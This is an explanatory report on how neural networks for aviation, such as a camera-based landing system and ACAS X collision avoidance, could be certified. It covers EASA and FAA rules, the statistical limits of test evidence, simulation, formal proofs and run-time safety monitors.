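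For simple quantities such as altitude or time of day, standard statistical tests can compare the data with the expected distribution. Images are harder to check because, as EASA notes, no one can list all possible backgrounds. The study with Daedalean proposed a more general check, a function that takes a set of images and estimates how likely they are to belong to the intended domain. Testing this function takes fairly little work because developers don't have to label any runways. But they can only test it on the kinds of images from outside the domain that they have collected, so a good result is weaker evidence about kinds they did not think of.

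### Finding leaks between training and test images

EASA requires three separate sets of data. Developers adjust the network's parameters on the training set, compare versions of the network on the validation set, and measure the finished network's performance on the test set. The test result is meaningful only if the test images are new to the network.

Suppose the company shuffles its 60,000 images and picks a fifth at random for testing. At 35 metres per second and ten images a second, the aircraft moves 3.5 metres between images, so neighbouring images are almost the same. About 96 percent of the test images would have an immediate neighbour in the training set. The network could score very well by memorising particular approaches.

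EASA explains independence as the sets having no data point in common, so a check for identical files would find no problem here. The shuffled images would still fail EASA's requirement for independent sampling, but an inspector would have to know to check for this. The origin records make that check easy, because the sets are not independent if images from flight 37 are in both the training and test sets. Where the records are poor, the MLEAP comparison between sets can flag test images that are suspiciously close to training images.

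All images from the same approach, and preferably from the same airport, should therefore go into the same set. Otherwise the network may learn the hangars and trees around a familiar runway. Retraining the network with the airports kept apart gives a further check. If it scores much lower than it did with the shuffled images, the earlier score was partly due to memorization.

A leak can also develop over time. If the network fails on the test set, the developers may study the failures, add similar training images and test again. After a few rounds, they have in effect trained on the test set. EASA cautions that this may invalidate the set and that the developers may then need a new one. For the landing network, that could mean another season of flying, so the developers have a strong incentive to reuse the old set.

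### Training and verifying the model

The data already reflects most of the important choices before training starts. The evidence from training consists of a record of the network's structure, the training software and hardware, and the settings and starting values, along with curves showing how the error fell. EASA also asks for evidence that the process is reproducible, because small changes in the data or the random starting values might otherwise produce a very different network.

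A smoothly falling training loss curve shows that the network fits the training data, but not why. If pilots flew nearly all the recorded approaches well, the runway will usually appear near the same place in the image. A network that mostly learned to predict that location would also produce a falling curve, but it would fail when the aircraft was badly off course, which is when its guidance matters most. Repeating the training might not reveal the problem, because every version could learn the same shortcut.

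After training, the company runs the network on the test set and passes the measured performance to the engineers responsible for the safety assessment. It tests the network against each requirement it can check at this stage. It also adds camera noise and other small disturbances to see whether the answers stay stable, and tests the network with difficult weather, images from outside the domain, and inputs designed to cause errors. EASA also asks for a mathematical limit on how much worse the network could perform on new images, which is hard to supply for large networks.

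The main risk at this step is that average results can hide poor performance in particular conditions. Suppose that the network is badly wrong on 10 percent of images taken in rain at dusk and on 0.1 percent of all others. If rain at dusk makes up one image in 200, the overall error rate is about 0.15 percent, which would look fine in a summary. But for a pilot landing in rain at dusk, the network would be badly wrong a hundred times more often than in other conditions. The company should therefore report results for each combination of conditions, along with the number of separate approaches used to calculate each figure. With one or two approaches per combination, many of those figures would mean very little, but it is better for the regulator to see that than to see only the average.

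### Moving the network to the aircraft

The company now freezes the network and converts it into a form the aircraft's computer can run. It may remove parts that were needed only for training, and round the parameters to fewer digits to save memory and time. EASA requires the developer to identify each change and assess its effect. The evidence includes limits on how far the converted network's outputs may differ from the original's, and comparisons showing that the outputs stay within those limits. It also includes requirements for memory and for the longest time a calculation may take.

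The average difference between the two versions can be small even when a few individual differences are large. A shift of one pixel in a runway corner is harmless close to the runway but corresponds to a much larger distance when the runway is far away, so a limit set only in pixels may be wrong. A correct answer is also of little use if it comes late. At 35 metres per second, a delay of 0.3 seconds puts the aircraft about ten metres from where the answer assumes it is.

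Verification on the aircraft's own computer completes the second half of the W. The company runs the test set again on this hardware, then tests the network together with the camera, the tracking program and the rest of the system. Repeating the test set gives good evidence that the conversion did not degrade the network, but it does not independently measure how well the network recognises runways, because the images are the same. If the company feeds in stored images, it also bypasses the camera. EASA lists differences between the cameras used in development and in service as a source of error, and only tests with the installed camera, behind its actual window, can show how large this error is.

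Most of the ways these records can mislead arise because the same people choose the conditions, the images and the tests. If they overlook something at the start, they do not notice it at any later step. Independent reviewers and a separately collected test set would probably help more than further analysis of the original images.

### The European rules in December 2026

In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) sorted AI into four levels by how much authority it has. The landing network could belong to any of them, depending on its use.

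| AI level | Role of the AI | Possible use of the landing network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers or analyses information, with no direct user and no link to decisions | Sorts recordings of past landings |
| 1 | Assists a person, who decides and acts | Marks the runway on the pilot's display |
| 2 | Decides or acts, while a person oversees it and can override it at any time | Steers the approach while the pilot watches |
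| 3 | Decides and acts under remote monitoring (3A) or with nobody involved (3B) | Lands an aircraft with no pilot aboard |

Issue 2 of the concept paper covers AI levels 1 and 2, which are separate from the assurance levels A to E. The highest assurance level it allows is C, or D for networks trained without labelled answers. EASA also rules out assigning lower assurance levels to separate items inside one AI component. That seems to exclude the runway-sign design in which two level D networks jointly support a level C function, at least if EASA treats the pair as a single component.

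The concept paper is not law, and EASA states that following it does not guarantee approval. EASA can still apply it to individual projects. EASA (2026) published Proposed Issue 3 in June, adding AI level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI (systems that work from explicit rules or knowledge). Comments were due by 12 August. On 5 December, EASA's *More information on the concept paper consultation* still called it "Proposed Issue 3", so Issue 2 remains the latest final version.

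The binding rules are at an earlier stage. On 10 November 2025 EASA published a first draft, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which builds on Issue 2 and sets general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. It covers AI levels 1 and 2 and systems that learn from data, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses as of September. EASA has planned a second proposal for 2026 to connect the general specifications to the existing rules for each area of aviation. Aircraft manufacturers need this proposal to know exactly what they must show.

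EASA is writing these rules because of the EU AI Act, the general law on AI that entered into force in August 2024. Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI on matters such as data quality, human oversight and robustness. These requirements apply to aircraft only indirectly, through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation law so that new aviation rules about AI safety components must take them into account. The landing network's developer would therefore deal with EASA under its aviation rules and would not need a separate approval under the AI Act.

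### The shared standard and the American approach

EUROCAE and SAE International are jointly writing an industry standard that should fill in many of the details. It is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Its first issue will cover networks trained on labelled data that do not learn in service, up to assurance level C. Information security and human factors are outside its scope. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for an FAA meeting, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The committee was then still working through about 1,800 comments from the first SAE ballot. In early December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December and a committee meeting on 7 December. Supporting material, including worked examples, is due in June 2027.

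Learning assurance fits awkwardly with older habits. In the slides, the committee describes a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. Yet the committee also describes safety in machine learning as a matter of performance thresholds and acceptable error. These views are consistent only if "correct" means that the network is wrong no more often than its requirements allow. Qualification then depends on whether the test data can support the claimed error rate.

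The FAA has no equivalent of EASA's draft rules, but its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* sets out principles and plans. The FAA plans to rely on existing requirements where it can, start with lower-risk uses, and adopt industry standards where appropriate. It proposes separate safety methods for frozen models, which it calls "learned" AI, and for "learning" AI, which continues to learn in service. EASA does not accept systems that learn in service for now.

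The two authorities differ more in how they describe AI and in the scope of their reviews. EASA requires an ethics-based assessment that includes questions about skills and fairness. The FAA leaves out wider social questions but treats biased data as a safety problem where the bias affects performance, as in a pilot-health monitor that works better for some ethnic groups. EASA calls its level 2 "human-AI teaming", while the FAA wants AI described as a tool or an algorithm and holds that it cannot be a copilot. The FAA reasons that describing a machine as a teammate can blur who is responsible and may lead pilots to expect it to fail in the ways a person would.

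For a landing network at assurance level C or D, these differences would probably matter less than they seem to. Both authorities want a frozen model, a stated domain and evidence from independent tests, and both have supported the joint standard. SAE Update (2024) reported that the committee had mapped its objectives to EASA's. *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the two authorities announced regular leadership reviews of certification pathways and flight-deck automation. EASA's published objectives are far more detailed, though nobody yet knows how to meet some of them.

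### Objections about burden and scope

Besides the duplicated work that Bezzecchi and colleagues fear, manufacturers face uncertainty about which methods regulators will accept. The FAA acknowledges that this uncertainty is a barrier to bringing products to market. Smaller organisations face a related problem. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, advises training schools to concentrate on level 1 systems for now, partly to avoid trouble with aviation rules, the AI Act and data-protection law at once. He adds that EASA expects no approvals at levels 2 or 3A before 2035.

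EASA takes a proportionate approach, in which the amount of evidence should depend on the risk and on how much people rely on the AI. An AI tool that drafts test cases may not need approval if engineers independently check everything it produces, but a tool whose output goes into safety work unchecked would. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) quotes EASA as encouraging "controlled experimentation" with AI in lower-risk areas.

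This is a sensible principle, but it may reduce the cost of data less than applicants hope. The landing network needs images of rain at dusk whether it advises a pilot or flies the aircraft, because the number of combinations of conditions to cover depends on the operational domain, not on the severity of a failure. Narrowing that domain would save more. EASA also suggests that low-risk applications might be allowed some overlap between their training and test data, but this is a poor way to save money. Keeping the two apart takes little effort if the company plans for it, and an overlap weakens the company's most direct measurement of the network's performance.

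The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that people must remain the sole decision-makers, that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses, and that AI should meet the same standards as any other aircraft system. EASA points to its limits on severity and its ban on learning in service. These restrictions do not fully meet the association's demands, because level 2 systems may take some decisions automatically and no one can follow the workings of a large network step by step.

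The association also wants companies to get pilots' collective consent, and to compensate them, before using the data that pilots generate. This matters for the quality of the evidence because recordings from ordinary flights are the best source of representative images, including the badly flown approaches and unusual weather that planned test flights tend to miss. A manufacturer that cannot reach an agreement with pilots may have to rely more on simulated images and on its own carefully flown approaches.

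## What test hours, simulation and mathematical proof can show

Good records of data and training show how carefully a company built its network. To learn how often the network fails, the company has to run it and count the failures, or prove that some property holds for every input it could receive. The simplest evidence of this kind is a long test with no failures.

### How long a test without failures must last

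If a component fails at a constant average rate of p times per hour, and each hour is independent of the others, its chance of running for t hours without failing is e^(−pt). This falls to 5 percent when t is about 3/p. When a component has run for 3/p hours without a failure and engineers claim "with 95 percent confidence" that its rate is below p, they normally mean that a component with a rate of p or worse would have had at most a 5 percent chance of lasting that long. This is different from a 95 percent probability that the rate is below p, which would also depend on what they had reason to believe before the test.

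Demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, the limit for a Major failure condition on a large aeroplane, takes 300,000 hours without failure. A hundred aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year could do that in one year. Demonstrating a rate of 10⁻⁹ takes three billion hours, which would take 1,000 aircraft a thousand years at the same pace. A single failure raises the required hours from 3/p to about 4.7/p, where p is the hourly failure rate to be demonstrated. If the company then fixes the fault, the earlier hours, strictly speaking, come from a different version of the software.

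At NASA, Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing cannot practically confirm very low failure rates. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, testers running one copy would wait about 1.1 million years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait about 114 years.

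Engineers could try to shorten the test in two ways. The first is to record how the failure rate drops as they remove bugs, fit a curve and extrapolate. In one experiment, a program failed on 98 percent of inputs after its first bug was removed and on fewer than 0.1 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. The second way, running the tests faster than real time, works better, but mainly for systems that act rarely. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a day needs about 1.3 years of testing. Flight controls and camera-based landing networks receive ten or more inputs a second, so testing at that speed would save them no time.

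Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. They showed that an observer who starts with no knowledge of a program and watches it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it a 50% chance of running for another 1,000, and a 10% chance of running for another 9,000. The observer would have to watch it run for a billion hours without failing to give it a 50% chance of lasting another billion. Littlewood and Strigini thought that software should have to meet numerical targets, as the rest of an aircraft does, but concluded that nobody could show that complex software met the most demanding ones.

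Later authors often credited Littlewood and Strigini with a fixed limit on the reliability that can be shown, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they replied that they had set no such limit, because what can be shown depends on the system and on the other evidence about it.

### How far prior evidence can shorten the test

That other evidence might include a simple design, careful checking or a good record with similar products. Bayesian inference is the standard way to combine it with test results. An assessor starts with a prior, a curve that gives the probability of each possible failure rate, and updates it with the results. But nobody can justify a whole curve, and when a test produces no failures, the conclusion may depend heavily on parts the assessor chose for mathematical convenience.

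Conservative Bayesian inference needs only one or two statements from the assessor, such as "I am 90 percent confident that the rate is below this goal". Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer. As *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains, this worst-case prior is a cautious reading of the evidence and need not be what the assessor believes.

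Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to self-driving cars. To show with 95 percent confidence that a car causes fatal accidents no more often than human drivers, the ordinary calculation requires 275 million miles without a fatality. An assessor who is already 90 percent confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million, while one who is 10 percent confident of this needs 476 million.

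In the worst case, the 90 percent sits exactly at the goal and the other 10 percent sits just above the limit, where a bad system is hardest to tell from a good one. The test then has to raise the odds in the car's favour from 9 to 1 up to 19 to 1, which is 95 percent. The same formula gives these figures for aircraft components if the goal is again a hundred times better than the limit:

| Failure rate to show, per hour | Ordinary calculation | 90% prior confidence in the goal | 10% prior confidence in the goal |
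|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 hours | 750 hours | 5,200 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 hours | 75,000 hours | 520,000 hours |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million hours | 7.5 million hours | 520 million ÷ 10 = 52 million hours |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion hours | 750 million hours | 5.2 billion hours |

Strong prior evidence could make an otherwise impractical test practical when the target is a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. At 10⁻⁹, it saves more than two billion test hours but still leaves far too many to run. An assessor who was already 95 percent confident before testing would need no test, but the safety case would then depend entirely on how the assessor reached that confidence.

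For conventional flight software, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, suggested that it comes from the possibility that the program contains no relevant faults. Let P be the probability that it has none, and f the chance that a faulty program fails on any one flight. The probability of n flights without failure is then

P + (1 − P)(1 − f)ⁿ

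If there is a 99 percent probability that the software has no faults, the probability that it never fails is at least 99 percent, however many flights the fleet makes. Flight tests and early service protect against the remaining 1 percent chance that it has faults. An aircraft type might make a billion flights in its lifetime but only about a thousand before approval, so Rushby and colleagues proposed building confidence in stages. The first tests need to give enough confidence only for six months of service with a few aircraft, and those months then support the next six with a larger fleet. They present this as the first scientific explanation of why software certification in aviation works.

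The explanation does not apply to a trained network, because the developers already know that it misreads some images, so P is practically zero. They could still argue that its errors are rarely dangerous, but they would need separate evidence. Zhao and colleagues expect the prior confidence to come largely from simpler safety systems around the network, which engineers can check by conventional methods. Past successes with the same training method would add little. Littlewood and Strigini's formula puts the next project's probability of success at (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n successes in n projects, so even after ten successes there would be a one-in-twelve chance that the next product misses its target.

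Strong prior claims also mean that a failure adds more to the required mileage. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a single fatality raised the requirement to 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion for a Bayesian who started with no particular knowledge. Changing the vehicle also adds test miles. Suppose the old version has driven the full 69 million miles it needed. If the assessor is 99 percent sure that the new version is no worse, the new version needs another 19 million. At 80 percent, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version did, because the assessor has no direct evidence that the new version meets the goal.

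Test evidence counts for less when operating conditions change. In a numerical example in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old conditions replaced only about 120 in the new ones. Years of flights in Arizona would therefore give a neural network used for landing some credit toward certification in Norway, but probably not very much.

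### Putting a bound on a network's error

Developers more often test a network on images than in flight, and report the share it gets wrong. The limit that EASA wants on a network's errors with new images from the same source is called a generalisation bound. One of the simplest comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a theorem about averages of independent measurements. For a finished network and n independent test images, the probability that the true error rate exceeds the measured rate by more than a margin g is at most

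e^(−2ng²)

If this is 5 percent and g is 0.001 (0.1 percentage point), n is about 1.5 million. Ruling out a gap that large in either direction takes about 1.8 million images. Halving the margin quadruples the number of images needed, and a margin of 10⁻⁵ would require 15 billion.

Hoeffding's inequality is pessimistic when errors are rare, because it allows for any error rate. If a network made no errors on 3,000 independent images, the 3/p rule would put its true error rate below 0.1 percent. If it misread 10 images out of 10,000, a direct calculation would put the rate below about 0.17 percent. A company with a good network therefore does not always need millions of images to support claims of this size.

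The company needs far more images if it wants a bound from the training images alone. From all the networks it could have produced, training selects one that happens to do well on those images. The simplest remedy is a bound that holds for every candidate at once. A network with 100,000 parameters of 32 bits each has 2^(3.2 million) possible settings. Hoeffding's inequality requires about 1.1 trillion images to hold the gap to 0.1 percentage point for all of them. More refined theories give tighter bounds, but according to Christensen and colleagues, EASA acknowledges in its own guidance that such bounds are typically too loose for large networks. In practice, the useful bound comes from a test set that the developers kept out of training and used only once.

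Even a very good error rate per image falls far short of an aviation target. At ten images a second, a network that misreads 0.1 percent of them makes 36 errors an hour. Most may do no harm, since a tracking program can ignore one bad frame among many good ones. But if every error were dangerous, Butler and Finelli's one-in-a-billion target for a ten-hour mission would allow an error rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. The safety of the landing system depends on how errors cluster and how the rest of the system handles them, which are almost impossible to infer from the average error rate.

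### Why flight data are rarely independent

All these formulas require independent samples, but neighbouring images from one approach are nearly identical, so a network that misreads one tends to misread the others. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of images by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of images per approach and r is the correlation between errors within an approach. With 100 approaches of 600 images each and a correlation of 0.5, the 60,000 images count as about 200 independent ones. With perfect correlation, they would count as 100, one for each approach.

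Landing approaches are not fully independent samples. A test campaign may use one aircraft, a few airports and two weeks of settled weather. Crews choose when to fly, and they may cancel in the conditions where the network would fail. To collect 1.5 million nearly independent samples, a company would need about 1.5 million approaches spread over the whole operational domain.

The runway-alignment network that Paul and colleagues analysed had 26,396 test images. If the images were independent and each answer counted as right or wrong, Hoeffding's inequality would limit the gap between the measured and true error rates to about 0.75 percentage points. But the images all came from simulated runs by one type of aircraft on one runway, taken at one frame per second. The network's average squared error was between 2.7 and 3.7 on the morning, afternoon and overcast sets, and 15.7 on the night set.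 A network trained only on afternoon images had an error of 3.3 in the afternoon and 68.9 at night. Testing it on more afternoon images would have made the afternoon figure more precise but would not have revealed the larger error at night.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, accept that treating successive decisions as independent is an approximation at best. An assessor can test how much a claim depends on that assumption, using the conservative Bayesian method developed in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022). Salako and Muhammad are mainly concerned with records that are too coarse. In their example, a car's safety monitor makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong, intervening needlessly twice and failing to intervene twice. A log that gives only the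 total number of errors doesn't distinguish the two kinds. They found that reliability claims based on such a log could be dangerously optimistic even when the assessor tried to use it cautiously. For the landing network, an error log should at least separate lost guidance from believable guidance to the wrong place.

### What simulation adds

Simulation is the obvious way to get more test hours. Ten thousand computers, each running a hundred times faster than real time, would simulate three billion hours in about four months. Few simulators that draw realistic camera images run that fast, but a simple model of two aircraft approaching each other might. A simulator also provides exact correct answers to check the component's output against, and it can repeat a scene with one thing changed or put the aircraft in situations too dangerous to fly.

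Simulation removes much of Butler and Finelli's objection about time. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long emulated tests feasible, so the remaining doubt was mainly about the test equipment and the oracle, the program or person that decides whether each outcome was correct. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the simulator omits some real effect, such as sun glare on a wet windscreen, that makes the network fail at 10⁻⁵ per hour. However long the simulation runs, this possibility alone adds 10⁻⁷ per hour to the expected failure rate, a hundred times the limit for a catastrophic condition.

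Engineers can also use a simulator to look for failures. A search program changes the wind, the light and the aircraft's position, keeps the changes that bring the aircraft closest to an accident, and tries further changes from there. A failure that engineers can reproduce in flight or with real images is excellent evidence that the network has a problem. If the program finds no failures, that is much weaker evidence that the network is safe, because the program may have searched in the wrong places. Engineers also can't use the number of scenarios it tried to estimate a failure rate, because it deliberately chose unusual ones.

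Importance sampling lets developers concentrate simulation on hard cases and still estimate the overall failure rate. Suppose that a combination of low sun and crosswind occurs on one approach in 10,000. If the simulator produces it on half of its runs, which is 5,000 times too often, each failure there counts as 1/5,000 of a failure in the estimate. This can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. But if the combination really occurs on one approach in 1,000, its contribution to the estimate will be ten times too low. Salako and Muhammad note that such accelerated methods typically need validated simulators or other strong inputs. The frequencies of rare weather are among the inputs that developers are least likely to have.

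Before a regulator gives credit for simulated hours, the developer has to show that the simulator is accurate in the respects that affect the network. The best method is probably to fly a set of real approaches, recreate each in the simulator, and compare the network's outputs scene by scene. Similar average error rates are not enough, because the network might fail on glare in real flights and on badly drawn trees in the simulator. The developer also needs to compare the aircraft's motion, the delays between camera and controls, and how often each condition occurs. Flight tests such as those of the X-62A, a modified F-16 that AI agents have flown, can supply comparisons for agents trained in simulators.

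Comparing a simulator's results with real flights gives evidence of its accuracy only in conditions that somebody has flown. The rare and dangerous cases, where simulation is most useful, have the fewest real flights to check against. Engineers can extend the evidence gradually, for instance by checking the simulated effect of a 20-knot crosswind against flight data before relying on the simulator at 25 knots, but at some point they are extrapolating.

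Real test data may also depend on simulation. When a monitor intervenes, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise, so a safe outcome doesn't show that the intervention was necessary. As Salako and Muhammad describe, analysts have to reconstruct the missing outcome with a model. A count of needless interventions may therefore depend heavily on simulation, even if it looks like observed data.

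### How a proof about a network works

Formal verification tries to prove a statement about every input in a stated range, whereas tests and simulations sample the inputs. Many neural networks consist largely of ReLU units, each of which adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero if it is not. Once it is fixed which units output zero, the network reduces to linear arithmetic that a computer can prove statements about.

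A fast proof method can fail on a true claim that a slower one can prove. Suppose a network has one input x, between 0 and 1, and two units. The first outputs the larger of 2x − 1 and zero, the second outputs the larger of 1 − 2x and zero, and the network adds the two. The total never exceeds 1. A fast method bounds each unit separately, and since each can reach 1, it can prove only that the total is at most 2. A slower method splits the problem into two cases. When x is above 0.5 only the first unit is active, when x is below 0.5 only the second is, and in both cases the total is at most 1.

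Proving that a neural network has a property can require checking every on-off pattern of its units. Two units have four patterns, while 300 units, still a small network, have 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues introduced in 2017, made such proofs practical for small networks by splitting a unit into its on and off cases only when it could not settle the question otherwise. They used it to check ten properties of early networks for ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance family for uncrewed aircraft. A typical property is that the network will not advise a turn towards an intruder close on one side.

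Christensen and colleagues describe Reluplex as the first solver of its type designed for deep networks, and note that the computation it needs grows exponentially with network size. Later tools are faster, but Christensen and colleagues cite a comparison on collision avoidance in which no tool was both complete and scalable. They add that proving selected properties does not prove that every advisory is correct.

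Proof is harder still for networks that process images. The developers of the runway network that Paul and colleagues studied cropped each picture, removed the colour and reduced it to 8 × 16 blocks, or 128 numbers, to make the network simpler to analyse with a verification tool called Marabou. Even at that size, nobody can define a runway in pixels, so nobody can state the property that matters. Engineers can prove a local property, for example that changing every pixel of a certain picture by up to 1 percent moves the estimated position by less than half a metre. Such a proof is useful against camera noise, but it covers only images very close to that picture, so the company must still ask whether it chose enough pictures of the right kinds.

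### Safety Nets for collision avoidance

Collision avoidance is an unusually favourable case because the precomputed ACAS X table already contains the intended answers. The table scores each possible advisory in each situation, and the system issues the highest-scoring one. Even a heavily reduced version of the table takes at least 4 GiB, while a recent flight-management computer has 512 MB of memory. Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) use neural networks to hold most of the answers and a small lookup table to correct the rest, a combination they call a Safety Net.

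They built one for each of two simplified, openly published systems. The horizontal system advises turns, and the vertical system advises climbs and descents. The team proceeded as follows:

1. They divided each input, such as distance or bearing, into a fixed set of values. Every combination of values is a grid point with a known best advisory.
2. They trained small networks on all the grid points, 40 networks for the horizontal system and nine for the vertical one. They kept no separate test set, because the networks only had to memorise a finite list. The overlap that would invalidate a test of an image network does no harm here.
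3. They ran the networks on every grid point and stored the correct advisory wherever a network was wrong.
4. In operation, the program rounds the situation to the nearest grid point and looks for it in the table of corrections. If it finds no entry, it uses the network's answer.

| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
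| Corrections in the lookup table | About 7,500 | About 810,000 |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the lookup table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Both systems would fit in current avionics, and the combined program returns the intended advisory at every grid point. Poor networks would make the table of corrections longer but would not change the advisories. For these systems, Christensen and colleagues can therefore replace the loose statistical bound that EASA requests with an exact result. The gap between measured and true error is zero as long as the inputs are grid points.

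The memory saving is less certain than the comparison with 4 GiB suggests. That figure is for a fuller version of ACAS X, whereas the two test systems are much smaller. The Safety Nets also keep only the best advisory and discard the scores. A plain list with one byte per grid point could hold the same advisories in about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one, which is less than either Safety Net uses. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would reduce the vertical system to about 20 MiB, so the method may well save memory. They would have to show this on the full tables, and they say that their sizes are no guide to a production system. They put the tables for a single part of ACAS Xu at up to 1.2 billion points, whereas a horizontal network in their study covers 53,792.

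Real aircraft are almost never exactly on a grid point. The horizontal system uses 41 bearing values around a full circle, which are nine degrees apart if evenly spaced. An intruder 20,000 feet away could then be about 1,600 feet to one side of the position for which the program looks up its advisory. The original systems blend the scores of neighbouring points, so the Safety Net may give a different answer from theirs between points, and the check does not show whether that answer is safe. An earlier study by Mathieu Damour and colleagues proved agreement over continuous regions, using 304,000 small boxes of inputs, but according to Christensen and colleagues it covered only one pair of aircraft speeds and one value for the time to closest approach.

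The table can also be wrong. Its designers calculated the best advisories from a model of how aircraft move, how pilots respond and how bad each outcome would be. If real pilots react more slowly than the model assumes, a perfect copy of the table will reproduce advisories that come too late. The DLR study also assumes that every intruder broadcasts its position. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and that this description may not match the real world. Finding such a mismatch requires encounter simulations and flight tests of the table itself, because checking a copy against the table cannot reveal it.

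The method extends to other functions whose inputs are few enough to list and whose correct outputs somebody can calculate, such as an engine-control table. It doesn't work for cameras, because even the tiny 8 × 16 runway image, with 256 shades of grey, has about 10³⁰⁸ possible versions, and no table gives the right answer for each.

### The FAA's research findings

The FAA research report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026) evaluated current verification and validation methods for uses such as autonomous flight control and collision avoidance. The research ran from September 2021 to September 2024, so it largely predates the newest work on proofs. The report finds that engineers need better methods for managing the uncertainty in trained models, and that safe use in critical systems will require significant advances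 in assurance and certification.

The report recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI, which goes further than the FAA's usual preference for existing requirements, although research recommendations do not bind the agency. The report also assessed run-time assurance, in which a separate function checks the AI component during flight, and contingency management, which determines what the aircraft does when something goes wrong. It calls for more research on real-time monitoring and on how people work with AI. Given the arithmetic above, the case for monitoring is fairly strong, because a simple monitor may be open to the kind of proof and prior confidence that are not possible for a large network.

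## Monitors, backup controllers and human override

Since nobody can yet prove that a large network is safe, a manufacturer may instead add a simpler system that takes over before the network causes harm, an approach called run-time assurance. A run-time monitor checks the aircraft's state, the network's commands or both against safe limits, and a backup controller flies the aircraft when the monitor trips. In the most common form, the Simplex architecture, a switch passes on commands from only one controller at a time. Run-time assurance can also be used without AI, and its best-known use protects aircraft from the failures of human pilots.

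In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*). His instructor, watching from another aircraft, ordered him over the radio three times to recover. At about the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the jet upright and pulled it out of the dive, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

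### When the monitor has to act

*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021), from the standards organisation ASTM, describes this design for uncrewed aircraft. The design surrounds an unproven "complex function" with four parts that developers must assure by accepted methods. The standard's ground collision avoidance example treats the pilot as the unproven part, since a licensed pilot may still become disoriented or pass out. The last column below applies the same design to an invented landing system.

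| Part | Ground collision avoidance | Camera-based landing |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | The pilot | The neural network |
| Input manager, which checks incoming data | Checks on navigation data | Checks on position, height and speed data |
| Safety monitor | Compares the predicted path with the terrain | Compares the approach with limits on position and descent rate |
| Switch | Gives control to the autopilot | Gives control to the backup |
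| Recovery function (the backup controller) | Rolls upright and pulls up | Climbs away |

The designer sets two boundaries. If the aircraft crosses the outer one, the protection has failed. The monitor trips at the inner one, and the gap between them must leave enough time for everything that follows:

time to detect + time to switch + time to recover < time left before the hazard

An aircraft can be in an unsafe state before anything has gone visibly wrong. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall, which has not yet crashed but can no longer avoid it.

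A rough calculation for a fighter shows how early a monitor must act to prevent a crash into the ground. A jet diving at 60 degrees and 300 metres per second loses 260 metres of height each second. If detecting the danger and rolling upright take two seconds, the jet loses 520 metres. It then loses another 1,150 metres in a pull-up at five times the force of gravity, which follows a curve with a radius of about 2,300 metres. The monitor must therefore trip at least 1,670 metres above the ground, or 6.4 seconds before the jet would have hit it. Each additional second of delay raises the required height by 260 metres.

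Designers can calculate the safe region in advance, or the monitor can repeatedly simulate the recovery during flight. Auto GCAS uses simulation, and acts when the predicted recovery path would come within a buffer distance of the terrain. Simulation suits complicated aircraft better, but its predictions become less accurate further ahead.

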